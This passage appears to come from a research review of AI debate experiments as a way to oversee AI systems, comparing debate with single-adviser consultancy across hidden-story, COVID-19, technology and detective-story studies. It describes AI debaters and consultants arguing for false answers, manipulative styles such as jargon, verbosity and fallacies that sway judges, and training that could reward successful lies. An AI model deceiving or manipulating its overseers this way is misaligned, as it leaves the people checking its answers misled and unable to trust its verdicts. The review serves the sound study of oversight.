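Michael and colleagues defend consultancy as a worst case, and a high average can indeed hide successful lies. If an AI system gives the right answer 95% of the time but 40% of its lies succeed, training on the verdicts will still reward the lies that work.

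Debate beat a worst case, but neither experiment with human judges tested whether it gives people better answers than asking a reliable model would.

Another question is whether the two sides need to respond to each other or the judge only needs to hear both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* included a "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither consultant responds to the other.

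| Accuracy of the AI judge | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage. On the harder ones, it accounted for 5.3 of the 9 points, and rebuttal may have added the rest. This fits the idea that debate helps mainly by bringing out evidence for both answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, but they were judging claims about COVID-19 rather than answering questions about a hidden story.

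### What one judge learned about a spy story

Michael and colleagues published a transcript of one such debate, about a story called "The Cool War". The story follows a Russian spy called Pashkov and his American rival, Colonel James. The judge had to decide why Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted the Cubans to take the blame for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge knew nothing about the story and began by giving each answer a 50% chance.

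| Round | What the quotations added | What the judge could now answer | Confidence in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two Cubans are under arrest and blame "a fat little Russian". Pashkov has said he favours trouble near the United States. | Who got caught, and what each side says happened | 30% |
| 2 | Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The colonel leaves through a window in a flying ambulance. | Which Russian the Cubans are blaming | 60% |
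| 3 | Pashkov pockets an invoice in the Cubans' room and later leaves it in a stolen car, where someone finds it. | How Pashkov framed them | 99% |

The drop in the first round happened partly because the judge overlooked the honest debater's mention of weapons, and later apologised for missing it. The judge twice asked the lying debater for the full scene in the Cubans' room. When the liar finally quoted part of it, the quotation included Pashkov taking the invoice, which helped the honest debater.

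By the end, the judge had the facts needed to explain the trick, and could also have worked out some things neither debater had mentioned. For example, someone who understood the trick would know that Pashkov didn't want the Cubans to leave Stockholm before the kidnapping he was planning, because they had to be there to take the blame. In a passage the debaters never quoted, Pashkov does arrange for them to stay in town.

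But the comments do not show whether the judge understood it this well. The judge gave two other reasons for the verdict: the honest debater's evidence came from later in the story, and the lying debater had not disputed it. A judge could notice both without seeing how the invoice made the Cubans look guilty. The judge also knew little about the rest of the plot. Neither debater mentioned Boris Knackenpast, the writer whose escape ends the story.

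Another judge considered the same question with a human consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Over 11 rounds, the judge asked for the opening and ending of the story and got a summary of most of the plot, but the consultant never mentioned that Pashkov had left the invoice in the stolen car. The judge ended up 60% confident in the wrong answer, despite having read much more of the story than the debate judge, and might well have scored higher on a general quiz about the plot.

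These transcripts show that a judge can reach the right verdict by learning one decisive fact, or the wrong verdict after learning a lot but missing that fact. Michael and colleagues picked the transcripts to illustrate their findings, so they do not show how often either happens.

### The second question

None of the four studies included a further question about the same story to test what judges had understood. Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate, from one to five, whether the debate had helped them understand the story better. These ratings measure the judges' own sense of their understanding, and judges gave them after seeing the correct answer, so finding out that they were right may have raised their ratings.

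Khan and colleagues had judges explain each verdict in writing, which comes closer to testing their reasoning. In one debate, the lying side claimed that a boy called Eddie taught his friend Teena about isotopes on a hike. The judge wrote that the conversation seemed to have taken place at dinner, not on the hike, which is why the claim was false. But Khan and colleagues analysed the explanations only for wrong verdicts, and Michael and colleagues did the same, so neither study shows how many judges reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

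A better test could use QuALITY's existing questions, of which there are about 20 for each story. Both teams let each judge see only one question per story, so that nothing learned from one debate could help with the next. This made sense for measuring verdict accuracy, but it prevented the teams from observing transfer. An experimenter could ask judges another question about the same story after the verdict, to test for transfer. One group would have read the debate, another only its quotations, and a third nothing. If the first two groups did equally well, the arguments would have taught the judges nothing beyond what was in the quotations.

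## Debates on claims about which the judge already has a belief

Judges in the hidden-story experiments usually had no idea of the answer before the debate, but people who check an AI system's claims about medicine or public policy will often have an opinion already. They may look for arguments that support it and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A debate could correct mistaken judges by showing them the other side's case, or it could give them better arguments for their mistaken belief.

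Three teams have studied human judges who started with a belief. One team's judges had opinions about public controversies. Another team's judges believed their AI adviser was usually right. The third team's judges often had mistaken ideas about technologies they knew little about.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited people in the United States with either mainstream or sceptical views and asked them to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some talked with two debaters and others with a consultant, and GPT-4o played all of these roles. Each person judged several claims.

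People judged claims more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, by 4 to 10 percentage points depending on the topic. On the COVID-19 claims, people who had heard a debate were right 70.1% of the time. Debate's advantage on these claims was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics.

Mainstream judges and sceptics did about equally well after debates, where the mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times those of the sceptics. After consultancy, their odds were only 0.70 times those of the sceptics. Debate's larger advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges therefore doesn't necessarily mean that debate works best for people who are already mostly right. It may mainly reflect how badly they did with consultancy. A single adviser may do more harm to people who start out right, because they have little to gain from an honest consultant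 and a lot to lose from a dishonest one.

Chance could explain both the gap between the two groups after consultancy (p = 0.11) and the difference in how much debate helped each group (p = 0.13). The experiment supports the claim that debate beats consultancy more firmly than any claim about which group benefits more.

Debate also improved calibration, and fewer judges abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one than after consultancy.

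The researchers used two language models to label how the advisers tried to persuade people in the arguments on the COVID-19 claims. Both models found conflicting evidence, meaning facts that count against a belief, in about two-thirds of debates and in 43% to 56% of consultancies. Stories and attempts to build rapport were rare. Debate judges therefore seem to have received more contrary facts than consultancy judges. This fits the evidence from the hidden-story debates that quotations helped judges more than arguments did.

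When test questions come from public controversies, most sceptics know which answer health authorities would give. A sceptic who wants to please the experimenters or be marked correct can therefore choose that answer without believing it. The accuracy figures do not distinguish these sceptics from those the debate persuaded.

### Trusting the adviser too much

A judge can also have a belief about the AI system itself. Someone paid to check an advanced system will probably assume it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) created this situation by telling people that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

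In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely and answered again. The researchers had put the questions directly to the model beforehand, and they gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Half the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. This amounted to a debate with one turn per side and no rebuttals.

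| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments and questioned the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003). Those who also read the arguments did not do significantly worse (p = 0.37), but they did not beat the model either, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

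Participants were less accurate than the model because they could not reliably tell when to disagree with it. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they missed about 103 questions that the model had answered correctly.

Some of the 72 successes had little to do with good judgement. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In four, participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. But in 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a system that tells a consistent lie.

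Reading both arguments helped people most when the model was wrong. On those questions, participants who had read them were more accurate than participants who had not (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The arguments seem to have helped by making people trust the model less. The average shift would have taken someone who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer to about 83% without the arguments, but only to about 74% with them.

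An opposing debater is supposed to provide this protection, but it had a drawback. Because the model was right three times out of four, people who trusted it more had better Brier scores (0.329 compared with 0.376, where lower is better). Whether more doubt helps depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

Participants in the second experiment had far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so after about 16 hours of research each, neither group was more accurate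 than someone who accepted every answer.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may have moved everyone's scores closer to the model's, including those of people who could have done better alone, but ten people are too few to be sure.

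After doing their research, the freelancers were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues quote some of the freelancers' explanations in a shorter 2026 account, also titled *Confirmation Bias*. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. The list of research questions did not help much, since experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

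These participants treated their own failure to find contrary evidence as a sign that there was none. The second experiment had no opposing debater who might have found that evidence, so it shows the problem but does not test whether debate would solve it.

In an experiment that Bowman and others published in 2022, people who chatted with a language model answered general-knowledge questions more accurately than unaided people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations and found that people who answered correctly had questioned the model for fewer turns than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy combines correct answers from the person and the model without requiring anyone to evaluate an argument. It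 would stop helping once the model could correctly answer every question that the person could.

### The same question before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues ran the clearest test so far of whether a debate can correct a judge's mistaken belief. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten narrow questions about each.

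Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound, or that they have not. They then answered one of the narrow questions, such as one about United States policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true option was that the government had banned these flights, which held back an existing market, and the false option was that it had funded exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea was not viable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

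Each participant then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Afterwards, participants answered the same narrow question again. Another group talked to a consultant instead of reading a debate. Nobody judged more than one debate, so what they learned from earlier debates could not affect their verdicts.

In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument seems good to anyone who believes supersonic airliners were never built, but anyone who remembers Concorde can dismiss it immediately. A judge's existing beliefs can therefore determine which side sounds sensible.

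The same debate also shows a weakness in the questions. The honest side dated the ban to 1973, three years before Concorde entered service, so it is unclear how the ban could have held back an existing market. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's publications but did not have experts check them, so some of the judges they marked wrong may have had good reasons for their answers.

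| | Consultancy | Debate, same question afterwards | Debate, new question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 80 | 92 | 89 |
| Correct before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| Correct after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Wrong before, right after | 20.0% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Right before, wrong after | 22.5% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Average confidence before | 57.4 | 58.2 | 53.1 |
| Average confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 | 57.1 |

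For judges who answered the same question twice, the improvement after a debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, adjusted for the number of tests), but the slight fall after consultancy is not. Carro and colleagues excluded people who failed a question about what they had just read or who finished very quickly, so the results describe fairly attentive judges.

### Did the debate inform judges or only unsettle them?

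A debate that merely confused the judges could have produced some of this improvement, because fewer than half of them were right to begin with. If all 92 had chosen their final answers by tossing a coin, about 27 of the 54 who began wrong (29% of all judges) would have ended up right, and about 19 of the 38 who began right (21% of all judges) would have ended up wrong. Accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%.

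After the debates, 19 judges (20.65%) moved from wrong to right and four (4.35%) moved from right to wrong. If every judge had tossed a coin, the first number would have been higher and the second much higher. If only some judges, chosen at random, had tossed a coin, those who began wrong and those who began right would have switched at about the same rate. But 35% of the judges who began wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who began right, and chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in 100. This suggests that the debates did more than unsettle the judges as a group.

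After consultancy, there was no such difference. Judges who started with the wrong answer changed their minds 41% of the time, and those who started with the right answer did so 44% of the time. We would expect this if judges followed a consultant who was as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

The results look less clear when the judges are split by their initial general belief. Those who began with the true belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, improved from 61.7% to 70.2% correct. Those who began with the false one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and account for 11 of the group's net gain of 15 correct answers. But their final score is also compatible with guessing, which would give about 50%, so the debate may only have destroyed their false belief without leading them to the right answer.

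These judges' confidence rose from 61 to 70, which suggests they were not just guessing, since people who were guessing should have become less sure. The honest side probably persuaded some of them, while others found new reasons for their original answer. Most were still wrong after reading an honest debater's case. Neither group's improvement is statistically significant by itself, so the contrast between the groups is only suggestive.

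Judges with false beliefs improved most in Carro and colleagues' experiment, whereas debate's advantage on COVID-19 claims was larger for people with mainstream views. These results do not conflict, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared each judge's answers before and after the debate, and a judge who starts out wrong has more room to improve. The COVID-19 experiment compared debate with consultancy. The same comparison in Carro and colleagues' results gives debate an advantage of about 12 points for judges with the true general belief and 10 points for those with the false one.

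### Better than before, but how good?

A final score of 57.6% means 53 of the 92 judges were right. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, the result would be at least this far from 50% about one time in six. With so few judges, the true figure could plausibly be from about 47% to 67%. The experiment shows that judges improved, but not that they ended up better than chance.

Both can be true because the judges started so low. Before the debate or consultancy, participants across all of Carro and colleagues' human experiments averaged 48.5%, so this group's 41.3% was probably partly bad luck. A group that started at the average and ended at 57.6% would have gained nine points instead of 16.

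Debate's advantage over consultancy is also clearer in the judges' improvement than in their final scores. Judges improved by 16 points after a debate and got worse by about three after a consultancy, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 30. Their final scores were 57.6% after a debate and 48.8% after a consultancy, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four. Improvement is the relevant measure of whether debate changes minds for the better, but training an AI system on the verdicts depends on how many are correct, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

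Language models weaker than the debaters answered about 80% of the same questions correctly without any debate, so a person who accepted such a model's answers would have done far better than the average debate judge. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed judges who consulted a leading model that was free to give its own answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is not an exception, because they assigned each consultant an answer instead of letting it choose.

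A supervisor cannot simply accept a system's answer when the system might lie. But the 80% figure shows how much accuracy people could lose by relying on their own judgement of a debate when an honest model is available.

### What confidence was worth

People's average confidence rose by 16 points after they talked to a consultant, although they were no more accurate. It rose by 10 points after a debate. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 73 does not mean the judge saw a 73% chance of being right. Still, a supervisor who relied on these ratings would have trusted consultancy verdicts more than debate verdicts, even though the debate verdicts were at least as good.

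The smaller rise after debate fits the idea that hearing a contradiction keeps people from feeling too sure. But Carro and colleagues did not ask judges how well they understood the subject, so judges may have been more cautious only because they knew that another capable system disagreed.

Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more often correct. Carro and colleagues combined the 92 judges with others who had read a debate but not yet discussed it in groups, then discarded verdicts below a chosen level of confidence. Of all verdicts, 61.3% were correct. Among those with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were correct, and raising the threshold to 85 increased this only to 75.0%.

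The higher threshold left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Of those, 75% were correct, compared with about 56% of the discarded verdicts. A developer who applied this threshold would therefore keep fairly good verdicts and discard nearly worthless ones, but a quarter of those kept would still be wrong. Confident verdicts were far more reliable in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but those judges had more training and could trust the quotations they saw.

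A developer who wants to train an AI system also needs to know whether the errors that remain after filtering are random or come from judges' false beliefs that debaters could learn to appeal to. Carro and colleagues did not tell their debaters what each judge believed, so their experiment does not show how well a debater could exploit that knowledge.

People who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than people who were more confident, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its direction is what one would expect if confident people hold on to their beliefs.

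### A question that the debate did not answer

The 89 judges in the last column of the table took a transfer test, in which the second question was about the same technology as the debate. After the debate on 1970s policy, for example, judges had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight that proved supersonic travel unworkable.

The judges answered their second question correctly 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% on their first. Judges who read about the same technology would probably give similar answers. Allowing for this, Carro and colleagues estimate that the true figure for the second question is between 49% and 67%, so the result is not clearly above chance.

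Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefits of debate carried over to new questions, because judges scored almost the same on a new question (58.4%) as on the debated one (57.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. But failing to detect a difference between two small groups does not show that they are the same. The plausible range for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of the new question to 13 points in favour of the debated one. If nothing had carried over and judges had guessed, they would have scored about 50% on the new question, 7.6 points below the score on the debated one. That gap is well within the range, so the data are consistent with both complete transfer and none.

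The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% is not good evidence either, because judges answered different questions before and after the debate, and the later ones may have been easier. All the questions came from the same set of 100, so the difference in difficulty was probably not large. Still, the experiment needed a control group that answered the second question without reading a debate.

The answers that the other four groups gave before reading anything can partly fill this gap. In those groups, people who held the false general belief answered 52 of 175 narrow questions correctly, or about 30%. In the transfer group, people with the false belief answered 23 of 48 correctly, or 48%, after reading a debate about a different question. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 50. Among people with the true belief, the other groups scored 64% and the transfer group 71%, a difference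 that chance could easily explain.

This comparison supports transfer better than Carro and colleagues' does, but it treats all judges as independent, even those who read about the same technology, and it singles out the group that improved most. A new experiment would have to confirm the result.

Even if the effect is real, judges may have carried over only a single fact. Carro and colleagues instructed each debater to argue from one of the two general statements and never to assume the other, so every debate about a narrow question was also a debate about whether the technology existed. A judge who came to believe that supersonic airliners had carried passengers could rule out the test flight in the next question without remembering anything else. Similarly, someone who has accepted that working quantum computers exist can reject the statement that the first one is expected by 2030.

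Unlike the second question about melting ice, this test would not separate judges who followed the reasons from judges who followed a confident tone. A judge who sided with the honest debater because of tone would also adopt the general belief that supersonic aircraft exist, and so would answer the second question as well as a judge who had weighed the evidence. A judge who believed the lying debater would carry that error to the second question just as easily.

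Replacing a false belief about a whole subject is still useful, since it helps with many questions at once. But to find out whether judges understood the reasons, an experimenter would need a question that neither the old belief nor the new one answers. The honest debater explained that the government banned supersonic flights because of sonic booms, the loud bangs that the aircraft make. The experimenter could ask judges whether the same objection would apply to a supersonic aircraft that nobody on the ground could hear. Judges would have to use what they learned about why regulators objected to Concorde, since knowing that it existed would not help.

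## Debates in which the style of argument was manipulated

Judges can reach the same verdicts whether they follow a confident tone or the reasons given. Researchers can test which they are following by changing how a debater argues while keeping the facts of the case the same. Liu and colleagues did this with detective stories that reveal the culprit at the end. Verdicts moved towards whichever side had the altered arguments, whether or not that side was right.

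### Four stories and four ways of arguing

The stories were short puzzles about a missing quarterback, a stolen diamond necklace, a missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had found most suspicious. Debaters could interpret the facts in their favour but could not invent any. The judges had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them.

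Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68. In each manipulated debate, only one side argued in the altered style. That side was right in half of these debates and wrong in the other half, so the effect of the style could be separated from the effect of being right.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points (95% interval) |
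|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the standard for weighing everything else | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
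| All four combined | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

Four hundred people recruited online each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if their verdict was correct. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of them for failing a question about the story or reading implausibly fast, which left 369.

### How far the verdicts moved

The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when its own arguments were manipulated and 49.7% when the second speaker's were. The reported shift of 8.6 points is half of this 17.2-point gap, because the gap includes the manipulation's effect twice, once for each speaker. Chance would rarely produce a shift this large (p = 0.002). No single manipulation had a significant effect, because only about 75 judges saw each one. The four estimates are also too close together to show that any style works better than another.

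The calculation assumes that first and second speakers gain equally from a manipulation, but the raw figures look less even. First speakers won 70.8% of verdicts in ordinary debates, slightly more than they won with a manipulation. Second speakers won 29.2% in ordinary debates and 50.3% with a manipulation. The manipulations may have mainly helped the side that was otherwise losing, although only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the percentages for those debates could easily be several points off.

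Six language models first judged every manipulated debate. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. The debates they kept were therefore not a random sample of jargon or long-windedness, and an ordinary debater who happens to use jargon would probably gain less than these figures suggest. This reasoning does not apply to a debater trained on verdicts, because training also keeps whatever wins, over thousands of rounds.

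The reported percentages imply that judges chose the true side in only 51.5% of all verdicts, while in manipulated debates they chose the side with the altered style in 58.6% of verdicts. If the debaters had been rewarded according to these verdicts, training would have encouraged the altered styles much more than being right.

The manipulations did not cause the low accuracy, since judges of the ordinary debates were right just as rarely (37 of 72). The stories are a more likely cause. In the briefcase story, one of four railway porters is a famous thief in disguise. The solution clears an elegant porter because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, which the detective thinks no sophisticated criminal would do. A careful judge could find this reasoning unconvincing and be marked wrong for disagreeing with the story's author. In the hidden-story debates run by Khan and colleagues,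 the honest side could usually quote a passage that settled the question.

### An opponent who could not answer

Liu and colleagues left the opponent's turns as they were in the ordinary debate, so that only one thing would change at a time. The opponent is meant to point out bad arguments, but this meant it never responded to the manipulation. When a debater offered a false choice, nobody mentioned a third possibility. When a debater added a supporting reason, the rebuttal ignored it, and a judge could reasonably conclude that the opponent had no answer to it.

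This matters most for verbosity, which produced the largest shift and was the only manipulation that gave the judge more evidence. A judge who is swayed by an additional reason that nobody has rebutted is not obviously biased.

Although both sides speak, the experiment therefore measures how judges respond to a manipulative style that goes unchallenged. It doesn't show whether a live opponent could undo the effect. An experimenter could test this by letting the opponent read the manipulated argument before replying, then comparing the verdicts with those from debates where the opponent's turns stay fixed. A smaller shift in the verdicts would mean that the opponent was countering the manipulation, while an unchanged shift would mean that the judges were failing to use its replies.

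### Whether speaking first is an advantage

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order because the true side went first in half of the stories. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the figures compare two stories with two others.

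| Story | Side that spoke first | Judges who were right | Full-story readers who suspected the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | True | 72% | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | True | 66% | 53% |
| School trophy | False | 51% | 86% |
| Missing briefcase | False | 29% | 58% |

The third column covers the 242 judges whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed. The last column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast on the puzzle website for the two suspects in the debate.

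Even if speaking order made no difference, the two stories in which the true side went first would take the top two places one time in six. The much smaller reported p-value treats all 369 judges as independent, although there were only four stories.

Some evidence suggests that the difficulty of the stories does not explain the gap. People who read the full text found the two pairs about equally hard, with averages of 68% and 72%. The six language models, judging the same ordinary debates as the human judges, did better when the true side spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts right, against 5 of 12). So the true side's case was probably not much weaker in the trophy and briefcase debates, unless the models are biased towards the last speaker. It is plausible that human judges favour the first speaker, but four stories are too few to establish this.

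Carro and colleagues avoided order effects by having both debaters write at the same time and preparing each debate in both orders. They chose this format because earlier work suggested that speaking second could be an advantage. Developers who train debaters can do the same, which would stop speaking order from favouring either side on average. A debater can't choose when it speaks if the order is random, but it can always use jargon, so judges' weakness for jargon is more dangerous in training than an order effect of the same size.

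### Judges who noticed the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. About 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates (30%) could identify which side the bias was on, and 33 (11%) could identify its type.

The 88 judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the manipulation may have led people to discount the argument. But the questions came after the verdict, so the verdict may instead have influenced the identification. Someone who has just decided that a debater is wrong will be inclined to call that debater biased. The figures would show the same pattern if nobody had noticed anything while reading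 and judges merely tended to name the side they had rejected.

Noticing the manipulation did not improve accuracy. Judges who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. Since that side was telling the truth in half of the debates, a judge who marked it down for its style would lose as many correct verdicts as they gained. Judges who said they were familiar with the type of bias in their debate followed it as often as everyone else, and experience of judging debates did not reliably help either.

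Liu and colleagues waited until after the verdict to ask judges about bias, because asking earlier would have put them on their guard. An experimenter could instead warn a randomly chosen half of the judges. Research on persuasion by a single AI system gives mixed evidence about what effect this would have. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit in its title. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 9.1 points on average.

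Debate judges already know that both sides want to win, so they would learn little from a general warning. They would probably learn more if an opponent quoted the faulty step and explained the error.

### Judges who cited physical evidence

Judges whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), while the rest were right 46% of the time (86 of 186). Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards physical evidence might help them, but say the association doesn't prove this. Their caution is justified because judges chose for themselves what to rely on and judged different stories.

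Of the 56 judges who relied on physical evidence, 53 had read about the quarterback or the necklace, the two stories on which judges did best overall. In the quarterback story, they were right less often than the other judges, 63% of the time against 76%. Their whole advantage over the other judges comes from the necklace story, where they were right 85% of the time and the others 25%.

The culprit in that story, Fiona, wears pointed heels that leave deep marks in carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose coat has large pockets. There is no mention of heel marks in the bedroom before the solution, so the honest debater could argue only that Fiona might have left some. A judge who chose Fiona for any reason would be likely to mention the heels, which count as physical evidence. Many who chose the colonel wrote that his pockets gave him the opportunity, and only two of the 13 judges who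 relied on opportunity in this story were right. The categories therefore partly record which suspect the judge picked, so physical evidence would be expected to go with correct verdicts.

Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the manipulations either. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all the judges whose explanations were analysed. A fair test of the advice to rely on physical evidence would give it to a random half of the judges and include cases in which the physical evidence points to the wrong person. Otherwise, debaters trained on the verdicts of judges who follow the advice would just learn to talk about physical evidence.

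### Whether confident judges are more often right

Carro and colleagues found that confidence helped identify correct verdicts, since 75% of the most confident ones were right. The experiment with detective stories contradicts this. Judges rated their confidence from one to seven, and the 107 who chose six or seven were right less than half the time. Neither group is large, and Carro and colleagues had only about 60 confident verdicts, but chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 25 percentage points between groups of this size.

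The manipulations did not make more judges confident. About 29% rated their confidence six or seven after a manipulated debate, roughly the same share as after an ordinary one. However, more confident judges were somewhat more likely to choose the manipulated side. Each additional point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of choosing that side, so a judge at seven had about twice the odds of a judge at three. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is one of many that Liu and colleagues examined.

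Prior knowledge is a better explanation. Someone who remembers Concorde has good reason to be confident about a debate on supersonic aircraft and is also likely to be right, but nobody has prior knowledge of who stole a necklace in a made-up story. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found something similar with a single adviser. People answered tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI system that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the truth gave the system an advantage only when people were already very confident of their own answer. These people may have known enough to check what it said.

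Knowledge of the subject can't be essential, though, because judges' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy in the hidden-story debates run by Khan and colleagues. Those judges had been given verified quotations and had practised calibration. The judges of the detective cases had one practice case and no way to check a claim, apart from noticing that the debaters disagreed.

The choice of stories may explain the rest. When the available evidence favours the wrong suspect, the people who find the case clearest will be wrong most often. Only 29% of judges identified the guilty porter in the briefcase story, so high confidence may well have predicted errors there. It could have predicted correct verdicts in the necklace story, and combining the two stories would hide both patterns. Liu and colleagues have released the responses, so other researchers can check each story separately.

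For now, the safest reading is that confidence is informative when judges can check the arguments against something, such as their own knowledge or a verified source. Developers should test a confidence threshold on questions with known answers before applying it to a different kind of question.

### Persuasion without an opponent

The debaters in the detective stories could change their style but had a fixed stock of facts, a limit that AI systems don't have in ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are in such conversations, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with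 an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | Additional change achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

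The elite debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

The AI's main advantage was that it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

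Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This is a correlation between group averages, so it does not prove that each additional claim persuades. A long list of claims might persuade people because it includes the one argument that suits them, or because they take its length as a sign of a strong case.

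Content seems to matter more than length. In the conspiracy experiments, *Just the Facts* found that an AI told to be concise wrote about half as much and very probably kept at least half its effect. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did much worse.

People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People felt they had learned more when the persuader made more claims, and this link was as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. When the AI had to write less, the feeling of having learned a lot fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Hearing more claims thus seems to increase people's sense that they understand, whether or not the claims are true, though nobody tested what these people had actually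 learned.

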